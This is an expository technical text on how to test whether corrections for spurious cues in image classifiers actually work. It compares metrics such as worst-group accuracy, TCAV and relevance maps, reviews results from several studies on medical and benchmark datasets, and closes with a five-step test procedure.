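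Worst-group accuracy shows whether a classifier still fails when the cue and the label disagree. Measuring it requires group labels and enough images of the rarest group. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 such images right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%. With only two images, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Worst-group accuracy also stays the same when a cue changes the classifier's score but not the predicted label. For example, if a ruler in the image raises the melanoma score of a real melanoma from 0.55 to 0.95, the prediction is correct with or without the ruler.

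A developer can instead insert the artifact into images of every class and compare accuracy with that on clean images. This tests the artifact's effect directly, but gains in one class can offset losses in another. Suppose a network correctly classifies 80 of 100 melanomas and 80 of 100 moles. If inserting a ruler changes this to 90 melanomas and 70 moles, accuracy is still 80%, although at least 20 predictions have changed. Pahde and colleagues found a similar problem with electrocardiograms, where an artificial signal barely affected accuracy but greatly increased false positives. A gap in accuracy can also remain after a successful correction if the artifact covers useful parts of the image.

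A relevance map gives a third measure, the share of the evidence that lies on the artifact:

share = (sum of |R(p)| over pixels p in the artifact region) / (sum of |R(p)| over all pixels)

This test works only if the cue occupies a specific part of the image, and someone must mark that part. Pahde and colleagues automate the marking. They compute how much each pixel contributes to the image's score along the artifact's CAV, then apply an automatic threshold to the resulting heatmap to get a mask. If the developer also used that CAV for the correction, an error in it affects both the correction and the test. Relevance in the marked area is also weak evidence that the network relies on the cue, since Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of normal networks often highlight a harmless tag.

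The fourth measure is the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5. If a step toward "ruler" raises the melanoma score for half the images and lowers it for the other half, the distance is zero, which suggests that rulers no longer favour either diagnosis. But the TCAV score tests only one direction, usually the one the correction targeted.

Suppose one unit in a layer responds to a ruler's edge and another to its printed numbers, so that adding a ruler changes the activation by (1, 1). The CAV captures only the edge, so v = (1, 0). Before the correction, the melanoma score has the gradient (1, 1) for every image. The TCAV score is 1, its distance from 0.5 is 0.5, and a ruler raises the melanoma score by 2. Fine-tuning with a penalty on v then changes the gradient to (0.01, 1) for half the images and (−0.01, 1) for the rest. The TCAV score is now 0.5 and its distance from 0.5 is zero, but a ruler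 still raises the melanoma score by about 1.

The distance can mislead even when the CAV is accurate, because TCAV counts how many responses are positive and ignores their size. If a ruler raises the score by 3 for half the images and lowers it by 3 for the others, the distance is again zero, although the ruler strongly affects every prediction. Conversely, a perfect projection makes every response zero, so none is positive, the TCAV score is 0, and the distance is at its maximum.

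### High accuracy with the cue still in use

Wang and Lu measured how much influence a cue keeps after a correction. They compared the predicted probabilities for an image with those for the same image without the cue:

residual = distance(corrected prediction, cue-free prediction) / distance(original prediction, cue-free prediction)

A residual of 0 means the cue has no influence left. The table shows their results on Waterbirds, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

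| Correction | Worst-group accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 0.89 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 |
| Last layer retrained | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| Background removed from the input | 85.7% | 0.36 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 |

Group DRO and retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to about 90%, but the background kept most of its influence on the probabilities. Removing the background from the image left much less influence but gave a lower worst-group accuracy, so the two measures rank the corrections differently. The exact residuals call for some caution because an uncorrected network should score 1 by the formula, but Wang and Lu report 0.89.

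Evidence Reset, the paper's own method, chooses a layer for each image and replaces the activations at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. It works best at layers where information about the cue has begun to spread but changing the original location can still alter the prediction. For most images, changing that location stopped altering the prediction at some point, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, so a later edit there leaves much of the cue's effect in place. The method's low residual partly results from its training, which rewards it for matching the cue-free prediction. It also needs a mask that shows where the cue is.

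### Information that remains without being used

A network can also keep information about a cue without using it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods that try to separate information about the disease from information about the cue. Their networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for predicting the cue. A penalty discouraged any statistical dependence between the two pairs:

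loss = classification error + λ · dependence(disease features, cue features)

In one experiment, the networks detected fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images. The spurious feature was the patient's sex, which matched the label in 95% of the training images. Müller and Berens tested the networks on balanced data and on "inverted" data, in which the correlation was reversed. A classifier that used only sex would have an AUC of about 0.05 on the inverted data.

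They also tried to identify the patient's sex from the two disease features, using the 30 most similar images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training | AUC, balanced | AUC, inverted | Sex identified from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
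| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing, which shows the network rare combinations more often, did almost as well on inverted data as the best methods, even though sex was easier to identify from its features than from theirs. Adversarial training left about as much information about sex in the features as rebalancing did, but its AUC on the inverted data was 20 points lower. The accuracy with which a probe predicts the cue is therefore a poor measure of whether a correction worked.

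In an experiment with handwritten digits, line thickness was the spurious feature. After training with one combination of methods, thickness could still be read from the digit features 98% of the time, yet the network had an AUC of 0.97 on inverted data, against 0.88 for standard training.

Müller and Berens treat separation as a goal in itself. The remaining information could cause trouble if someone later retrains the last layer on biased data. Across their three datasets, they got the most consistent results by combining rebalancing with a penalty on distance correlation, which is zero only when two sets of features are independent. The mutual information penalty worked about as well but was much slower, taking 501 minutes on the digits compared with 3 for the combination.

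A correction also appears more useful when the correlation in training is stronger. On the digits, no method improved much on standard training when the correlation was 85% or lower, but the best gained 25 to 30 points at 98%. Results from an extremely biased dataset may therefore exaggerate the benefit on ordinary data.

### Five corrections with very few counterexamples

The ClArC methods and CFKD had been tested mostly by their own developers. Delzer and Bender compared them with Group DRO and deep feature reweighting under difficult conditions. P-ClArC projects out the cue's direction, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it, and CFKD adds edited images that a teacher has judged.

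Four of the five datasets each had 800 training and 200 validation images. Delzer and Bender made two versions of each. In the "both classes" version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images of each class. In the "one class" version, that was true of only one class, and the cue was evenly split in the other. Each minority group had eight training and two validation images. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural correlation between follicle type and size.

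The table shows accuracy averaged equally over the four groups, using true group labels for every method that needs them.

| Dataset and cue | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness, both classes | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares, one class | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
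| Smiling, watermark, both classes | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, one class | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, gender, both classes | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, one class | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital, both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
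| Cancer in tissue, one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicle type, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was the most consistent, with the best result in six of nine cases. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four cases and RR-ClArC in three. On the one-class tissue data, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged while worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong.

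The study is not an independent test of CFKD. Bender developed the method, and Delzer is a co-author of the 2025 paper on it. The two papers report CFKD results that match to the first decimal place on all five datasets they share, so these results probably come from the same experiments.

The set-up also favoured CFKD. As in the earlier experiments, CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data. Deep feature reweighting normally uses held-out images, but here it had to reuse 32 training images in most cases. The networks usually classified these perfectly already, so retraining had almost nothing to correct. On the follicles, deep feature reweighting had 372 images, some of which the network still misclassified, and it came within about a point of CFKD.

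All methods except CFKD need group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their relevance maps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine cases. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on plots of the data, already knowing the cue. SpRAy was nearly perfect for background brightness, but only a fifth of the unsmiling faces it placed in the minority group belonged there. It sorted some tissue images by a black bar and some faces by background colour instead of the intended cue.

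Averaged over the five cases, accuracy fell by 0.8 points for Group DRO and by 3.2 to 3.9 points for the other three methods. Individual results varied much more. RR-ClArC's accuracy dropped from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, below that of the uncorrected network, but rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the two-class squares, where the labels had barely changed.

Such swings probably come from choosing settings with too few validation images. In the "both classes" version, the two minority groups had four validation images between them. A classifier that guesses on these groups gets all four right one time in 16, so a search over 100 settings could produce about six perfect scores by luck. For P-ClArC on the one-class hair data, correcting layer 1 scored best on the validation images, but correcting layer 6 worked best on the test set. Ordinary validation accuracy was no better a guide, since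 the uncorrected tissue classifier for the "both classes" version scored 99.0% on validation data and 55.3% on the balanced test.

### Several shortcuts at once

Delzer and Bender deliberately studied one cue at a time. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) showed why this isn't enough. It introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for training a classifier to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the car in 95% of the training images, and both are wrong in only 0.25%.

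The worst group is usually the one in which both cues are wrong, so worst-group accuracy can hide changes in the other groups. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate gap for each cue, which is the accuracy on data with the training mix minus the accuracy when only that cue is wrong. They found that many methods reduced reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on another. For example, Alavi (2026) later found in *Peel, Don't Whack* that Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to images that a first network got wrong, closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

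Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but none of the validation pictures do. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested.

Measures of reliance on the same cue can disagree. A ResNet-50 was trained on images with altered textures, which should make it rely less on texture. Its accuracy on cartons was 52 percentage points higher when they had a watermark, compared with 40 points higher for standard training, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark. But the watermark reduced the overall accuracy of the network trained on altered textures by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for standard training. This suggests that it relied less on the watermark, although its accuracy was lower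 to begin with.

Alavi uses a simplified linear model to explain how removing one shortcut can reduce accuracy. Suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 4 and the object 3. Each weight is added if its cue supports the right answer and subtracted if it doesn't, and the classifier is right when the total is above zero.

| Group | Before correction | Background's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
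| Only the background is wrong | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the object is wrong | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both are wrong | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

With the correction, the network now fails on cars with an unusual object. It relies on the object no more than before, but the background no longer outweighs the object, so the object determines the prediction. Worst-group accuracy is 0% both before and after the correction, so it doesn't show this change.

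Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two spurious features, the background and a watermark. Removing the background's influence raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting for both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

A test that counts changed predictions can also miss shortcuts when a network uses several at once. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs using images with eight artificial cues. Altering one cue rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven still supported it, so the test detected no shortcuts in three of five networks. Measuring how much the class score changed revealed all eight.

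Results from different papers are hard to compare. On UrbanCars, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% in Alavi's experiments and 66.2% in those of Wang and Lu, who averaged over two types of network. A developer choosing between corrections needs to test them on the same network and data.

### A test procedure

These results suggest five checks for a corrected classifier. TCAV scores and relevance maps can help explain a failure, but they are not enough to show that a correction worked.

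1. Set aside test images from every group before making the correction, and do not use them to choose settings. Include groups in which several cues are misleading at once. Report accuracy for each group, with its uncertainty, and test on data in which the usual correlation is reversed. If a rare group has only a few images, collecting more of them may be more useful than trying another correction.

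2. Insert the artifact into clean images of every class, and remove it from images that have it. Vary its design, size and position, and record changes in the class score as well as changed answers. Compare the effect with that of a harmless edit of the same kind, such as replacing one forest with another. When Alavi used general changes such as cropping as the comparison, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits. With edits of the same kind, it flagged none. A person should also check a sample of the edited images, because an edit that alters the lesion or the bird makes the result meaningless.

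3. Look for substitute shortcuts. Measure the effect of every other known cue before and after the correction, then repeat the search for unknown cues on the corrected network. Any CAV used in this search should be fitted again, since the correction may have changed how the network represents the cue.

4. Check for collateral damage on clean images, class by class. Include classes for which the removed concept is valid evidence, such as digits for "digital clock". For a medical classifier, report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that doctors will use, because an average can hide a rise in missed cancers.

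5. Test the classifier on data from hospitals or other sources that supplied no training images. This can expose a shortcut that nobody has listed, but good results do not rule out a cue that also works at the new hospital, such as a chest drain. The external images therefore need group labels for the known cues too.
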